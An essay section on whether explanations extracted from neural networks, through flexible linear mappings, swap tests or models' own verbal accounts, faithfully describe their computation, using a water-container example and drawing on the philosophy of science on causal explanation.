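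Sutter and colleagues describe their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and two of their results show its limits. The mapping failed when the test sentences contained names that had not occurred in training. In a task that involves checking whether short lists of numbers are equal, one of three algorithms stayed near chance (50%) even with the flexible mapping, apparently because the mapping was still not flexible enough. It therefore seems worthwhile to check any extracted process in two ways, by fitting the mapping on some levels and testing it on very different ones, and by fitting the same mapping to an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores high, a high score on the trained network is weak evidence that the extracted process is faithful.

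#### Linear mappings can cheat too

Linear mappings can also make an unfaithful explanation pass a swap test. Suppose the container network stores the gap between the levels, $v$, and a number for the redness of the water, $c$, which it never uses. We can describe the same state by $c$ and $w = v - c$, a linear change of coordinates that loses no information. In the base run, the water is clear and the levels are 80 and 20, so $c = 0$ and $w = 60$. In the source run, the water is red and $c = 10$. If we copy $c$ from the source run into the base run and leave $w$ alone, converting back gives $v = 60 + 10 = 70$, and the network predicts 78 and 22 instead of 74 and 26. This makes it look as though redder water keeps the levels further apart. An account in which the network first subtracts the redness from the gap and later adds it back will pass every such swap, for any levels and any colour.

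*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in language models. The effect arises from a direction that separates the inputs, here the colour, and an unrelated direction that controls the output, here the gap. The paper tests a rule that English doesn't have, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one ("the woman next to the counter are"). A nearly rotational linear mapping made it look as though Pythia followed this rule.

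Their other case is more worrying, because researchers had seriously proposed it. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. A published benchmark suggests that language models may compute this carry too. In Llama 3.1, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, a linear mapping identified two dimensions in which swapping the carry changed the tens digit as expected. But deleting both dimensions lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. The apparent carry can therefore control the sum, but the model barely needs it to compute the sum. Sutter and colleagues add that networks sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

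Researchers disagree about whether such mappings are a fault. In an earlier exchange, Makelov and colleagues called a similar effect an interpretability illusion, and Wu and colleagues replied that a mapping may legitimately use directions that have no downstream effect on the output. Méloux and colleagues read Wu's side as also making a practical argument, that the explanation can still be used to predict and control what the network does. This is a fair defence if the aim is control, since copying the redness does change the predicted levels. But a process explanation should describe what happens without intervention, when the redness has no effect on those levels.

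Under Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition, a network implements a computation only relative to a class of permitted mappings. They think the choice of class should depend on what the explanation is for. They connect this to an old debate in the philosophy of mind, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical object implements almost any computation if the mappings are loose enough. Geiger and colleagues recommend judging an explanation by how well it supports generalisation and prediction. This is consistent with the failure on new names, but it doesn't determine how flexible a mapping may be. Sutter and colleagues also give no rule for this and advise deciding case by case.

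### Explanations in words

A researcher can ask a language model, or a vision-language model shown a film of the containers, why the level in B rose. The model will probably answer that water flowed from the fuller container. That answer is correct, but the model may have produced it from the many descriptions of water in its training text, regardless of how it forecast the levels. Ordinary training on text doesn't reward a model's explanation for describing the computation behind its other outputs.

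We can test an extracted explanation once we state it as a definite claim. If the explanation is that flow depends on the difference in water levels, the model's forecasts should change when the difference changes and stay the same when only the total amount of water changes. If they don't, the explanation is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. If they do, we would still need to intervene on the model's activations to check that it computes a difference.

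The rule a language model states for arithmetic can differ greatly from the computation it performs. A model asked how it adds 27 and 64 is likely to describe carrying the one, but the result for Llama suggests that at least one apparent carry inside the model has little effect on its answer. Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to a language model's arithmetic and found systematic errors, so the formula that described the model's behaviour was not the rule of arithmetic. The language models that predicted unlabelled forces badly could presumably recite Newton's law, but this is weaker evidence because nobody had told them that the numbers were forces. None of these experiments compares a model's verbal explanation of a physical event with the activations behind its forecast of that event.

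A verbal explanation can be useful without being faithful. The planning robot that learned about boiling water took its candidate processes from a language model, then used its own recordings to fit and compare them. This did not require the suggestions to describe how the language model worked.

### Opaque models and scientific explanation

Philosophers of science disagree about whether a network that nobody can interpret can provide causal explanations. *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning* (Buijsman, 2023) describes the main positions. López-Rubio and Ratti argue that molecular biologists who want the best predictive performance from machine learning "cannot even in principle elaborate fully-fledged mechanistic explanations". Sullivan and several others think that scientists can learn more than predictions from a model without understanding its inner workings. Their main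 condition is that enough scientific evidence connects the model to the phenomenon. Räz and Beisbart have criticised this view at length, and Buijsman sides with them.

The container example shows what is attractive and what is unsatisfying about Sullivan's condition. Hydraulics experiments have long established that a pressure difference drives water through a pipe, so a network that predicts flow from water levels fits into a causal explanation. But the network mainly adds numbers to a cause that the experiments had already identified. For a lava lamp or a flame, where the relevant variables are unknown, we would have much less knowledge to connect the network to.

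Buijsman argues for a positive answer in a different way. He adopts an account on which explaining an event means giving its cause and being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. He argues that networks can help find causes if researchers build them for that purpose. For example, a network can help test whether two variables are independent given a third. The researcher generates artificial data in which they are independent given the third, then trains a network to distinguish this data from the real data. If the network can't do better than guessing, the variables are probably independent given the third, and the causal graph needs no arrow between them.

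Another method, from Lachapelle and colleagues, is closer to extraction. It trains a small network to predict each variable from all the others. For each pair of variables, it multiplies the weights along every path from input to output and adds up the products. If the total is zero, there is no arrow from the input variable to the predicted one. The method then searches for the loop-free graph that best fits the data. The amount, level and pressure of the water in B each predict the other two perfectly, so there would be candidate arrows in every direction, and the best-fitting graph need not have the true order. Buijsman acknowledges that no arrow in such a graph is guaranteed to be correct.

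He is even more cautious about networks trained only to predict. Newer techniques can extract causal equations from these networks, but he expects the equations to often be wrong. They may omit a common cause or represent a shared effect as one, and the networks tend to violate laws such as the conservation of energy. He regards the equations as starting points for new explanations and warns that accurate predictions don't guarantee good explanations.

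Part of the disagreement is about whether a scientific explanation has to be faithful to the network it came from. If the aim is to understand water, it doesn't, because the linear law explains the flow even though it misdescribes the network, and would do so even if a scientist had reached it by a lucky guess. Faithfulness matters more to someone who has no independent way to test the law, because the network's record of accurate predictions supports an extracted explanation only if it describes what the network does. Even then, the record covers only the conditions in which someone has checked the predictions. To find out which law holds for the water at a difference of 2.0, someone has to fill one container that much higher than the other and measure the flow.
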